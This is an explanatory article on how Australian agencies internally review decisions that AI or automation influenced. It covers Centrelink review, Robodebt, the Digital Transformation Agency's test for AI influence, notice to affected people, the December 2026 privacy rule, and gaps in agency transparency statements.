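# Internal review of Australian government decisions influenced by AI

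## How Australian agencies review their own decisions

Internal review is a government agency's reconsideration of its own decision. A person who thinks the agency got a payment, debt, disability plan or tax assessment wrong asks for a review, and an officer, usually a different and more senior one, decides the matter afresh. Most of the large Commonwealth schemes require this step before the independent tribunal that hears disputes with government will take a case.

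A computer program, or an officer acting on its output, now makes many original decisions, and some of these programs use artificial intelligence. The same legal standards apply whether a person or a machine decides, according to *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), an Attorney-General's Department consultation paper on reforming this area of law. The same routes of review also apply, although Parliament mostly designed them with a human decision maker in mind.

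### One disputed payment

Suppose a woman received JobSeeker Payment, the main unemployment benefit, for part of a year. Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink payments, later decides she earned more than she reported and owes $3,000.

Social security law gives the power to make that decision to the Secretary of the responsible department, its most senior official. Services Australia processed about 3.7 million social security and welfare claims in 2023–24, so the Secretary cannot decide them in person. Instead, the Secretary formally gives the power to officers, who are called delegates. The Secretary may also arrange for computer programs to make decisions, as the Department of Social Services' *Steps in the social security review & appeals system* explains; Parliament added that power in 2001. A delegate, a program, or a delegate relying on a program could therefore have made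 the decision about the debt, and in each case it is the original decision.

The woman has two options inside the agency, according to Services Australia's page *Explanations and formal reviews of a Centrelink decision*. She can ask for an explanation, and an experienced staff member who had no part in the decision will aim to call her within 14 days and will fix any error they find. She can instead request a formal review straight away, by phone, on a form or at a service centre. Both are free, and she can ask the agency to pause her repayments while she waits, generally for six months at first.

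An authorised review officer (ARO) conducts the formal review. Services Australia's staff instructions, *First contact about a decision and the internal review process*, describe the ARO as a senior officer independent of the original decision. The ARO tries to speak with the woman, examines the facts, law and policy, and considers any new information she sends, such as payslips. The ARO can then leave the debt decision unchanged, vary it, or set it aside and make a new one.

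She can ask for this at any time because the decision is about a debt. For most claims and entitlements, someone who asks for a review more than 13 weeks after hearing of the decision can still win, but may receive the money only from the day they asked. No statute sets a deadline for the ARO. Services Australia aims to finish within 49 days but warns applicants that its queue may make that impossible. In a submission to a national inquiry, the community legal service Basic Rights Queensland described the reviews as slow and inconsistent, with clients waiting six months or longer.

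The Administrative Review Council advises the government on the review system. Its *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* records that Services Australia does not publish how many internal reviews it receives, how long they take or how they end, so outsiders cannot tell how often an authorised review officer (ARO) changes a decision. The nearest public evidence comes from the next stage, review by a tribunal. In 2022–23 the tribunal then in place received 7,433 social security payment cases for first review and changed 1,954 decisions, a ratio of 26 per cent. The ratio rose to 49 per cent in 2023–24, when the cases included a number about an old and unlawful method of apportioning income. People who go to a tribunal are not a random sample, so these ratios do not measure how often AROs make errors. Still, 26 per cent is high given that a senior officer has normally already decided these cases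 afresh.

If the ARO upholds the debt, the woman can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART), which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. Unusually, the ART can review social security decisions twice. The first review is free and informal, and she will usually be the only party taking part. If she loses, she has 28 days to apply for a second review, in which the department normally appears against her. Either side can appeal the second decision to the Federal Court on a question of law, and from there, with permission, to the High Court. Under the new tribunal's Act, she can also take a question of law to the Federal Court directly after the first review.

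### What each body can change

Internal review examines administrative decisions. Broadly, these are decisions of an administrative character, usually made under a statute, that settle a matter for the person concerned, such as a refusal, a grant, a debt or a cancellation. A preliminary step, such as a program pulling records into a file, is generally not a decision in this sense, even if it affects the result.

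AROs and the tribunal both do merits review. They take the place of the original decision maker, look again at facts, law and discretion, and reach the "correct or preferable" decision. A decision is "correct" when it is the only one the law allows, and "preferable" when the law leaves room for judgment and it is the best option. The NDIA runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability, and its *Reviewing our decisions* (2026) gives an invented example of each. Aimee applied to join the scheme at 70 and was correctly refused, because its age rule excludes her. Jasmine believes she needs more than the $3,000 for therapy in her plan, and the reviewer has to settle on the amount that best fits the evidence.

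The tribunal has this power only where another law gives it. It has no general authority over government decisions, according to a guide to its Act published through Right to Know, a freedom of information website. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *We can review a range of decisions made by Services Australia* states that the tribunal also cannot investigate a complaint about Centrelink, consider a claim for compensation for defective administration, or change the law it applies.

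A court on judicial review decides only whether the decision was lawful. If an officer misread the woman's payslips, an ARO or the tribunal can correct the figure, but a judge will not normally recalculate the debt. A judge can set the decision aside if the agency misunderstood the Act, ignored something it had to consider, or had no evidence for the debt. The agency then usually has to decide again, and it may lawfully reach the same result if it doesn't repeat the error.

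The Commonwealth Ombudsman is separate from these levels of review. It investigates complaints about how agencies behave, and can also open an investigation without a complaint. It can criticise agencies, make recommendations and report to Parliament, but it cannot replace a decision. Its advantage over an ARO, who sees one file, is that it can examine a whole system. Its report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* concerned rule-based software, not AI, that cancelled the payments of job seekers who had not met their obligations. The investigation covered 964 people whose income support had stopped without anyone considering their circumstances as the law required. The head of the employment department paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, but the system cancelled the payments of another 45 people after that date.

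### The routes in five schemes

The Commonwealth has no single statute on internal review. Each scheme has its own rules, which differ in ways that matter to applicants.

The NDIA's guideline of September 2026 sets out the current process for reviewing disability support decisions. For aged care, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviewing decisions* explains who reviews a decision and how long they have, and My Aged Care's *Request for an Internal Review of a Decision Form* gives the time limit for requesting a review after an assessment of a person's care needs. Taxpayers can object to a decision under Part IVC of the Taxation Administration Act 1953. If an agency refuses to give someone documents, they can request a review under the Freedom of Information Act 1982.

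| Scheme | Who reviews | Time to ask | Time to decide | Required before the tribunal? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security | ARO, a senior officer with no part in the original decision | No limit for most decisions; 13 weeks to protect full back pay | Aim of 49 days, no legal deadline | Yes | Services Australia |
| Disability support (NDIS) | NDIA staff member with no part in the original decision | 3 months | Aim of 60 days | Yes | NDIA |
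| Aged care | The original decision maker, or an uninvolved officer at an equal level | 28 days, in writing | 90 days | Yes | Department of Health, Disability and Ageing; My Aged Care |
| Tax objection | Tax officer acting for the Commissioner of Taxation | 60 days, two years or four years, depending on the decision | No fixed deadline; after 60 days the taxpayer can demand a decision within a further 60 | Yes; the taxpayer may then choose the Federal Court instead | Taxation Administration Act 1953 |
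| Freedom of information | Officer other than the original decision maker | 30 days | 30 days | No; the Information Commissioner's review normally comes before the tribunal | Freedom of Information Act 1982 |

In the aged care entry, unlike in the usual picture of internal review, the reviewer need not be senior to the first officer and may even be the same person. In the department's worked example, about a 78-year-old woman who has had several falls, an uninvolved officer reviews the decision and raises her priority from medium to high. Using an uninvolved officer is presumably the better practice, but the department does not present it as the only option.

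Under NDIS law, unlike in the social security process, an internal review starts automatically if the NDIA fails to decide a request for a plan variation within 21 days or a request for a plan reassessment within 90. The 60-day review period then begins. The right to internal review ends after three months, and the person then has to make a new application or ask for a change of plan. Because the agency treats a request to change a plan separately from a request for review, the Queensland Law Handbook (2025) advises people to ask explicitly for a "section 100 internal review", after the section that creates the right.

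Some decisions cannot be reviewed at all. An NDIS participant cannot seek review of a budget reduction, according to the NDIA's *How to request a review of a decision*, or of a refusal to let them spend their funding on a substitute for a listed support. Anyone advising on a disputed decision therefore has to begin with the list of reviewable decisions in the relevant Act.

Of the five schemes, only freedom of information allows a person to skip internal review and go straight to an outside reviewer, the Information Commissioner. Services Australia sends applicants a notice of their review rights with its decisions under the Freedom of Information Act, and offers to explain a decision before they ask for a formal review.

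New South Wales instead has one general procedure, set out in its Administrative Decisions Review Act 1997, for decisions that the NSW Civil and Administrative Tribunal can review. A person seeking internal review applies in writing, normally within 28 days. The agency must choose a suitably qualified reviewer from its own staff who, as far as practicable, was not substantially involved in the original decision. The reviewer can affirm, vary or replace that decision. If the person has heard nothing after 21 days, the law treats the internal review as finished, and the person can go to the tribunal.

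That last rule puts the consequences of delay on the agency. No equivalent rule protects a Centrelink applicant waiting for an ARO. The Administrative Review Council asked in 2025 whether social security law should set time limits for AROs, and was still working towards a final report a year later, according to its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026).

### AI and other automation

Automated decision-making (ADM) means using a computer system to make a decision or carry out a step in it. Most Commonwealth ADM involves no AI. The Attorney-General's Department describes the typical system as relatively simple and rules-based, meaning that people write the rules in advance and the program applies them. The department's standard example is software that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Another example is the system for drone noise certificates, where a low-risk application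 can go through automatically.

An AI system produces predictions, recommendations or other content without anyone having spelled out each step. In machine learning, the common form, developers supply examples, and the software derives a statistical pattern from them and applies it to new cases. The department's example from government is the biometric assessment of a person's identity. Software can check whether a face matches a stored photograph, for instance, without an official having written a rule about how far apart the eyes should be.

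A reviewer who doubts a rule-based result can, with access to the rule, compare the rule with the Act and work through the case by hand. If the rule misstates the law, the error will be the same for everyone with the same facts. A machine learning system may have no readable rule to compare with the Act. Its errors may come from old or unrepresentative training data, and may affect only some groups of people.

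The program does not have to make the final decision in either kind of system. It can recommend an outcome, or produce a preliminary assessment that an officer then adopts. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets policy for government technology, has a test for when AI has "materially influenced" what an official did.

The Attorney-General's Department found provisions allowing automated decisions in 46 pieces of primary legislation. These provisions were written at different times and are not consistent with one another. Some only permit a computer to decide, while others add safeguards.

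### Robodebt

Australian discussions of automated government often refer to Robodebt, a scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of social security. The scheme matched tax records against Centrelink records and calculated debts using simple arithmetic, not AI. The calculations were wrong for many people.

The error was income averaging. Entitlement to the payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records showed earnings over longer periods, often a full year, and the scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose the woman with the disputed debt earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or $26,000 for the year, and received JobSeeker Payment in the other 13, when she truthfully reported earning nothing. Averaging assigns her $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have had $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was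 out of work, and therefore to owe a debt. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and the departments already held data showing that many recipients' earnings were not steady.

Officials had matched these records before, but staff had checked the discrepancies. Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the new scheme withdrew human investigation and oversight. The agency sent people to an online system and in effect left them to disprove the debt, although the law required the agency to have evidence for it. According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

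Those people were formally entitled to internal review. The Administrative Review Council has collected evidence given to the Royal Commission and to parliamentary committees, including reports that the agency refused some applicants a review by an ARO or diverted them to a less formal reassessment, and that others received too few reasons to know what to challenge. In Carney's assessment, the Ombudsman did not press the question of whether the scheme was legal. The scheme lasted more than three years before it ended in court. On 27 November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court made orders declaring a debt of this kind unlawful because averaged income could not by itself show that the person owed anything.

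The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement that added $475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported on 7 July 2023, recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review. It also recommended that departments disclose on their websites that they use automation and explain in plain language how it works.

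## Deciding whether AI influenced a decision and telling the person

A person who asks for internal review has a better chance of succeeding if she can say what went wrong. If she doesn't know that an AI system read her income records, she can't ask whether it read them correctly, and the reviewing officer may not think to check. Somebody in the agency has to recognise that AI influenced the decision and then tell her.

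No general Commonwealth law requires an agency to decide whether AI influenced a decision and tell the person affected. The fullest instructions are in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). The tool is a questionnaire that government teams use to assess the risks of a planned use of AI. The guidance's section on contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge what an agency does, advises agencies to notify a person when an AI system has materially influenced an administrative action that has a legal or significant effect on that person.

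### The Digital Transformation Agency's test

"Administrative action" covers making a decision, exercising a power, and performing a function or duty, as well as refusing or failing to do any of these. For example, if software misfiles an application and nobody answers it, the agency's failure to decide is an administrative action. The term also covers preliminary steps that don't decide the person's case, so the guidance can call for notice of a step that no one has a right to have reviewed.

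An AI system can materially influence an action in three ways. It may automate the whole action with little or no human oversight. It may automate a component of the action, again with little or no oversight, as when a computer handles the first two parts and a person handles the last. Or its output may be likely to influence what a person does, for example by recommending a decision or supplying "substantive analysis" to inform one.

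If a decision signed by an officer meets the test, it will usually be under the "likely to influence" part. Because likelihood is enough, nobody has to prove that the officer followed the system. That is sensible, since an officer who saw a recommendation months ago may not know how much it swayed them.

An action has a legal effect if it affects someone's legal status or rights. Examples include granting or refusing a statutory benefit, imposing a penalty, and changing a person's rights under a contract. The definition sets no minimum amount and does not require the effect to be harmful. An action has a significant effect if it affects a person's circumstances, behaviour, interests or choices. The agency's examples include access to housing, health, disability and aged care services, and to necessities such as food and water. This part of the definition matters most where nobody has a legal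 entitlement, as in a support program with more applicants than places.

The test applies only to AI. The government's AI policy uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* and its accompanying appendices reproduce it. Under that definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that only applies a formula written by officials probably falls outside the definition. Robodebt's income averaging applied such a formula, so a new scheme that worked the same way might not call for any notice under the guidance.

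### Seven versions of one decision

The answers below apply the Digital Transformation Agency's wording to seven invented systems, using the case of the woman with the disputed $3,000 JobSeeker debt. The debt clearly has a legal effect on her, so the only question is whether AI influenced the decision.

| What the AI system does | Did it materially influence the debt decision? |
|---|---|
| Corrects the spelling in the decision letter | No |
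| Sorts the files that are waiting for an officer | Usually not, but unclear if delay changes the outcome |
| Summarises her payslips and bank statements | Unclear; probably yes if the officer relied on the summary |
| Drafts the reasons for the decision | Probably not if the officer had already decided; probably yes if the draft came first |
| Scores how likely she is to have under-reported her income | Yes if the officer used the score; unclear if it only selected her file for checking |
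| Recommends a debt of $3,000 | Yes |
| Raises the debt and sends the letter | Yes |

Spell-checking is clearly at the low end of AI influence. The AI policy treats grammar checks in off-the-shelf software as an incidental use that needs no special oversight. An officer should still check what the tool changed, not just what it is called. A writing assistant can alter a finding, for example by changing "you may have been overpaid" to "you were overpaid".

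Queue sorting normally affects when an officer decides, not what the officer decides. If the woman receives her letter in May instead of March and the debt is the same, a notice about the sorting would not help her much. In other services the order matters a great deal. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), gives the example of a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline so that staff can decide whose call to take first. The formula is not AI and the example illustrates a different rule, but it shows why an agency can't dismiss all sorting as clerical, since the decision that matters most to a caller in danger may be her place in the queue.

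Document summaries are harder to classify. Suppose the woman sent 40 pages of payslips and bank statements, and an AI system reduced them to one page but left out a payslip showing she earned nothing in one fortnight. An officer who read only the summary would have decided on incomplete evidence, unlike one who read all 40 pages and used the summary as an index. The result under the Digital Transformation Agency's test depends on whether the summary was "substantive analysis", which the guidance does not define. Summarising involves judging which facts matter, even though it can look like clerical work.

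Regulators have treated summaries differently. Victoria's information commissioner (OVIC) lists them in *Public transparency when using AI and automated systems* (2025), alongside predictions and recommendations, as output that has a human impact when an organisation relies on it in making the final decision. In May 2026, the OAIC asked the public whether the new privacy rule would cover a fictional case in which staff at an aged care agency use a chatbot called GPTea to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend whether they are eligible, then make the final decision themselves. The OAIC left the question open. The recommendation alone would bring GPTea within the Digital Transformation Agency's test. If the chatbot produced only the summaries, the answer would again depend on how far the staff relied on them.

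The guidance does not address whether it matters when an AI system drafts the reasons for a decision. If the officer worked through the records, settled on $3,000 and then asked the system to write up the reasons, the system did not influence the amount. If the system produced a finished letter before the officer had formed a view, the draft served as a recommendation. Where a law requires the agency to give reasons, giving them is arguably an administrative action in its own right, because it performs a duty, and one that the AI has influenced even if the officer decided first.

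An officer who sees a risk score of "87 out of 100" beside the woman's name has received analysis likely to influence the decision. But an agency might use the score only to choose which records to check, and not show it to the officer who checks them. The wording could be read to mean that the system then had no influence on the debt, because the officer looked only at the payslips. It could equally be read to mean that selecting the file was an automated component of the action, since without it she would have no debt. The second reading seems better if the score selects some groups of people more often than others, because a reviewer who looks only at one person's payslips will never find that problem.

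Full automation and AI recommendations clearly meet the test for AI influence. A recommendation still meets the test if an officer approves it without reading the file, because little human oversight and likely influence both count towards it. A recommendation that the officer rejected probably counts too, although a notice about it would be less urgent.

When it is unclear whether AI influenced a decision, the agency could ask whether the officer might reasonably have seen the evidence differently without the AI's output. If so, or if nobody can tell, it should notify the person. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends erring on the side of greater disclosure when labelling AI-generated content, and the same approach suits decisions about people's money and services.

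### What is compulsory

The advice to notify people is only guidance. The Digital Transformation Agency uses "should" when describing individual notices, and warns agencies not to treat the guidance as legal advice. The compulsory steps are in the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, whose second version took effect on 15 December 2025.

The policy's section on assessing uses of AI, published as the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, states that agencies must check every new use against a set of criteria during the design phase and document the result. A use is in scope if it meets any one of these:

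- its use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm
- it will materially influence administrative decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment
- the public may deal with the AI directly, or its output may significantly affect them, without human review
- its designers intend it to use personal, sensitive or security classified data
- the Digital Transformation Agency has directed that the use carries elevated risk.

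A system that recommends social security debts would meet at least the criteria on administrative decisions and personal data. The agency must then complete an impact assessment and carry out the agreed risk treatments before deploying the system. It must also record the use in an internal register, monitor it, and update the assessment if the use changes materially. For a high-risk use, a board or senior executive must oversee the system, and the agency must report the use to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least every 12 months.

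None of these steps involves writing to the person whose case the system affected. An agency may replace the assessment tool with its own process, but that process must integrate all of the tool's provisions, so it can't leave out contestability. The agency can still complete an assessment and decide not to notify individuals without breaching a mandatory requirement of the policy.

Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin these assessments, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with uses they have not yet assessed. Until then, a person may dispute a decision that involved an AI system nobody has assessed under the policy.

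Registers will not always show whether AI influenced a particular decision either. For a general tool such as Microsoft Copilot, the policy lets an agency assess the whole product as a single use, at its highest level of risk, or assess each use separately. A single entry for Copilot would not show that an officer had used it to summarise one woman's payslips. To send accurate notices, an agency needs a record of AI use on each person's file.

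### What to tell the person, and when

Under the guidance, a notice should state that an AI system materially influenced the action, set out the person's review rights and explain how to challenge the result. It should be up to date, concise and easy to understand, without being legalistic or vague.

A notice could contain all of this and still be of little use. The woman cannot tell from "An AI system materially influenced this decision" whether the system misread her payslips, matched her with the wrong employer or estimated her income from other people's. In separate advice on explanations, the Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes a global explanation, of how a model broadly works, from a local one, of why the model came to a specific result. It also suggests concentrating on the factors that mattered most and explaining why the system produced one outcome instead of another. Someone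 disputing a debt needs a local explanation that identifies which fortnights the system queried and which records it used.

The guidance suggests notifying people before the action or at the same time. In its example, an applicant acknowledges that AI will help assess the application, and to what extent. Early notice gives a person the chance to send better evidence or point out something unusual in her circumstances. But it can't explain a decision that hasn't been made, and she may have forgotten the notice by the time the decision arrives. An agency would do best to notify people both before the decision and with it.

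The woman with the debt never applied for anything, so the agency had no application form on which to warn her about the AI system. It could tell her when it first asks about her earnings, and again in the letter that raises the debt. A notice that arrives well after the decision can harm people in schemes with short time limits. Someone with 28 days to seek review of an aged care decision could lose most of that time before learning that AI was involved.

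A model notice for the woman's case, in which an invented AI system recommended the debt, might read:

> We used an AI system to help decide that you owe $3,000. The system compared the earnings you reported with your employer's payroll records, found higher earnings in the records for four fortnights, and recommended this debt. An officer checked the recommendation against the payroll records and made the decision. The enclosed table shows the four fortnights and the figures we used. You can tell us if a figure is wrong or a record is missing. You can also ask us to explain the decision or ask for a formal review, both for free. In a formal review, a senior officer who had no part in the decision will reconsider your case from the start and can change the result. You can ask for a review at any time, and you can ask us to pause your repayments while you wait. You can call the number at the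 top of this letter or send us the enclosed review form. You can also ask for a copy of what the AI system produced about you.

The opening sentence and the final paragraph cover what the guidance recommends. The account of what the system did, the table and the offer of a copy go beyond it by giving her something specific to check. The sentence about the officer must be true in each case. If the officer approved the recommendation without opening the payroll records, this should be stated in the letter. It would be better for the officer to open them before the letter is sent.

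The guidance lets agencies publish little or nothing about a use of AI where publication would, for example, significantly increase the risk of fraud. That exception applies to public information, and the advice on individual notices has no equivalent. An agency can tell the woman that a system flagged her earnings without revealing the threshold for flagging.

The reviewing officer needs the same information. The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to disclose AI output to their own staff and decision makers as well as to the public. A reviewer who receives a one-page summary of the woman's income should know that AI wrote it.

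### How the advice has changed since the pilot

The Digital Transformation Agency piloted an earlier version of this advice, *Contestability*, which stated that merits review "includes internal review conducted by the agency" as well as external review. The 2025 guidance states that merits review "may include" internal review, or external review by the Administrative Review Tribunal. The 2025 wording is more accurate because a person has a right to internal review only where legislation provides for it.

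Unlike the pilot text, the newer guidance advises on who should conduct the review. It asks agencies to consider their processes for internally reviewing an action that AI has influenced, and suggests "another or more senior officer". This standard is loose because a colleague of the same rank would meet it, whereas social security reviews go to a senior officer independent of the original decision. The guidance on challenges also does not specify whether the reviewer may rely on the same AI system. If the system's summary omitted a payslip, a second officer who starts from that summary will be missing it too.

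Other changes widen the circumstances that call for a notice. In the pilot, a non-legal effect had to be "similarly significant", which suggested comparing it with a change in legal rights. It now has to be "significant", and the examples include disability and aged care services. The Digital Transformation Agency also added the advice on timing and the recommendation that people have a "timely" opportunity to challenge an action. In both versions, using AI should not reduce the review rights people would have if a human had made the decision.

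### The privacy rule that starts on 10 December 2026

From 10 December 2026, Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) 1.7 to 1.9 in the Privacy Act 1988 require certain organisations to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies. Unlike the advice on notices, this requirement is legally binding. It applies to Commonwealth agencies and to private companies with an annual turnover above $3 million.

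The duty arises when three conditions are met. The organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests, for better or worse. The program must use personal information about that individual.

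According to the legislation's explanatory memorandum, which the OAIC quotes, a program's work is "substantially" related to a decision if it is a key factor in facilitating the human's decision making, and "directly" related if it has a direct connection with making the decision. In the OAIC's example, a Microsoft Excel formula that works out a person's age from their date of birth may be directly but not substantially related to a decision. The formula that scores callers to the crisis hotline is both directly and substantially related.

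The privacy rule covers more kinds of software than the Digital Transformation Agency's test. It extends to any computer program, including one that follows fixed rules, so it would cover the arithmetic behind Robodebt. But its "key factor" standard is harder to meet than the Agency's "likely to influence". An AI summary that an officer read along with the original payslips might have influenced the decision enough to call for a notice under the Agency's test without being a key factor.

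The OAIC announced its final guidance on 30 September 2026 in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that using AI to summarise a document will not generally trigger the new requirements unless the output helps to make, or substantially informs, a significant decision. Human approval does not automatically exempt a system. The relevant factors include how much the decision maker relies on the output, whether they can override it, and how closely the organisation has built the system into its process.

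An organisation covered by the rule must publish the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds in which a program plays a substantial and direct part. It doesn't have to disclose commercial-in-confidence information. To cover decisions like the one about the woman's debt, the agency might state that it uses reported earnings and payroll records in computer programs that make, or help to make, decisions about overpayments.

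She would learn almost nothing about her own case from that entry, not even whether a program handled her file. If the agency automates small debts and gives larger ones to officers, overpayments could appear on both lists, and she would not know which process produced her $3,000 debt. She also would not learn what result a program produced about her, which records it used or whether an officer disagreed with the result. And she would have to find the privacy policy herself, whereas a notice would come with the decision.

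A missing entry in an agency's privacy policy is also weak evidence that no program was used. The agency may have judged that the program was not a key factor, or it may have made the decision before the rule started. APP 1.7 did not yet require an agency that used a program to raise debts in November 2026 to say so in its privacy policy.

The OAIC acknowledges that the rule creates no duty to notify individuals, no right to request information and no right to contest a decision. In its research, 89 per cent of Australians believed they should have a right to know when automated decision-making that could affect them uses their personal information. Since 1 July 2026, Western Australian public bodies covered by the state's privacy law have had to notify people when they use automation and personal information to make significant decisions about them. They must also explain on request how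 they use the automation, and allow people to ask for human intervention.

At the Commonwealth level, the Law Council of Australia argues in *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) that privacy law can regulate automated decisions only to a limited extent, and calls for a legal duty to notify anyone affected by a decision that involved significant automation. iTnews reports in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that the Attorney-General is leading work on a framework for federal agencies. Until Parliament enacts such a duty, the woman will usually hear about the AI system only if the agency chooses to follow the guidance.

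## Finding AI influence that was not disclosed

If nobody tells the woman with the $3,000 debt that AI helped to produce it, a freedom of information request would confirm that the agency had used automation but, as Carney points out, she would have to know enough to make one. Even then, an agency that described a system's workings only in cabinet papers could keep those workings secret, because the government rejected the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation to repeal the automatic exemption for cabinet documents.

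The authorised review officer (ARO) may know no more than she does. The file might contain her payslips, a page of typed notes, a debt calculation and a letter with an officer's name at the bottom. The file would look the same whether the officer had worked through the payslips or pasted in a chatbot's answer. The name shows who took responsibility for the decision, but it is poor evidence of how they reached it.

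The woman can get around part of this problem because a freedom of information request need not mention AI. She can ask for every document the agency used or produced in deciding that she owed money, including summaries, scores, drafts, notes and system output. That wording would cover anything an AI system produced, provided the agency kept a copy, even if she doesn't know the agency used one.

### What agencies publish

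She might first try to find out whether the agency uses automation at all. In October 2025 the OAIC tested how easily a member of the public could do this for 23 agencies with statutory authority to use automated decision-making (ADM). Its staff ran keyword searches and read each agency's website, its AI transparency statement and its plan under the Information Publication Scheme, the part of the Freedom of Information Act that requires agencies to publish information about how they work. The review covered every kind of ADM, from simple calculators to machine learning, so its findings are not specific to AI.

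| What the agency published about ADM | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed that it used ADM in making decisions | 4 | 17% |
| Mentioned ADM without confirming that it used it | 9 | 39% |
| Did not mention ADM | 10 | 43% |
| Published guidelines or policies on using ADM | 0 | 0% |

The four agencies that disclosed their use of AI were the Australian Taxation Office, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. None of them explained clearly how they used it.

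The other 19 may not have been hiding anything, since an agency can have authority to use ADM without using it. The OAIC did not ask them. It looked for outside evidence, such as media articles and independent reviews, and counted two of the 19 as likely users, although its agency-by-agency results mark outside evidence for three. In a prominent AI transparency statement, one regulator gave an assurance that AI made no decisions without human oversight. Its website did not mention ADM, but its online portal calculated fees automatically, and the explanatory statement for the relevant legislative instrument referred to this. A person who read only the AI statement could easily have concluded that the regulator did not use ADM.

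The OAIC considers the use of ADM to be "operational information", which the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish. This could help some applicants, because section 10 of the Act bars an agency from disadvantaging a person by applying an unpublished rule or practice if they could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. Suppose a program used the woman's average wage for any fortnight without a payslip, and the agency had never published this. She could argue that she would have sent the missing payslip if she had known. The agency might reply that the OAIC's guidelines did not list ADM as operational information at the time of the review.

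The government's AI policy has separately required most departments and many agencies to publish an AI transparency statement since February 2025. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, started looking for these statements six months after that deadline. They could find no public list of the statements or of the agencies that had to publish them, so they wrote a program to run repeated Google searches across government websites. They then searched the site of each federal body on a list from the privacy regulator, first automatically and then by hand. After checking their results against the Digital Transformation Agency's records, they had 110 statements, some of them voluntary. A team member read and coded them all.

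The researchers could not find a statement for 30 bodies that the policy potentially covered. One was the NDIA, so a person disputing a disability plan at that time may have had no statement to consult. The policy only encourages some bodies to publish, so a missing statement is not always a breach. The Digital Transformation Agency listed 92 bodies that it appeared to regard as fully compliant, including the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014.

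Of the 110 statements, 14 reported no use of AI and another five left it unclear whether AI was used. Fourteen did not address human oversight, and half of those came from bodies that were using AI. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the Digital Transformation Agency's own wording. One of these was the Treasury's, which stated that it did not use AI in ways the public might directly interact with, or be significantly affected by, without human intervention. Weatherall and colleagues point out that this could mean that the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, that the AI has only minor effects on people, or that it has major effects but a human is involved. Someone disputing a decision would need to know which of these meanings was intended.

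In November 2025, a second team found 101 statements and 72 bodies without one (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*). Their count of missing statements is higher than the first team's, probably because the first team excluded bodies that another agency's statement might cover. They also found that agencies often assure readers of human oversight but seldom explain, for example, how staff check the output or how often they intervene.

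Pan and colleagues also identify a gap in what counts as AI. The tax office, like other agencies, excludes rule-based analytics, but a rule can come from machine learning. Suppose officials learn from a model that people with three or more employers often under-report their income, and then write "check anyone with three or more employers" into an ordinary program. The program follows a fixed rule, so the tax office need not mention it in the statement, even though the rule may carry over any faults in the model's data.

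Statements can also become less informative over time. In April 2026 the Department of Education removed its examples of AI use, which had included sorting correspondence and legal review, according to *Department of Education*, a page on APS AI Tracker, a website that tracks changes to these statements. In the same revision, the department said it now kept an internal register of its AI uses. The AI policy does not require agencies to describe that register in their statements, so the public could be told less about the department's AI even though the department knows more about it than before.

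### How the AI's part drops out of the file

An officer can remove the evidence that AI was used without meaning to hide anything. In the debt case, the officer might copy an AI summary of the woman's records into a file note and close the window. The note would look like the officer's own work, and if the summary left out a payslip, the ARO would see no sign that anything was missing.

Editing can have the same effect. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses AI to prepare draft advice and recommendations for staff to consider, according to the August 2026 version of its statement, as recorded in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. The department says staff treat AI output as a starting point and do not use it for decision-making. That distinction is hard to maintain when the draft recommends a result. An officer might rewrite every sentence of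 a draft refusal without reconsidering whether to refuse, and the final document would then express the system's conclusion in the officer's words.

Busy officers have a reason to work this way. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes how predictive AI could recommend the result reached in the most similar past cases and generative AI could write the reasons, leaving an overworked decision maker to approve both. Perry (2025), a Federal Court judge, treats the use of generative AI in giving reasons as high risk. Written reasons are normally an ARO's best evidence of how an officer thought about a case, but if a system wrote them, they may describe thinking that nobody did.

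A risk score can leave even less evidence. If the agency used it only to select the woman's case, the score may never appear in her file, and an ARO would learn about it only by asking why the agency had selected her.

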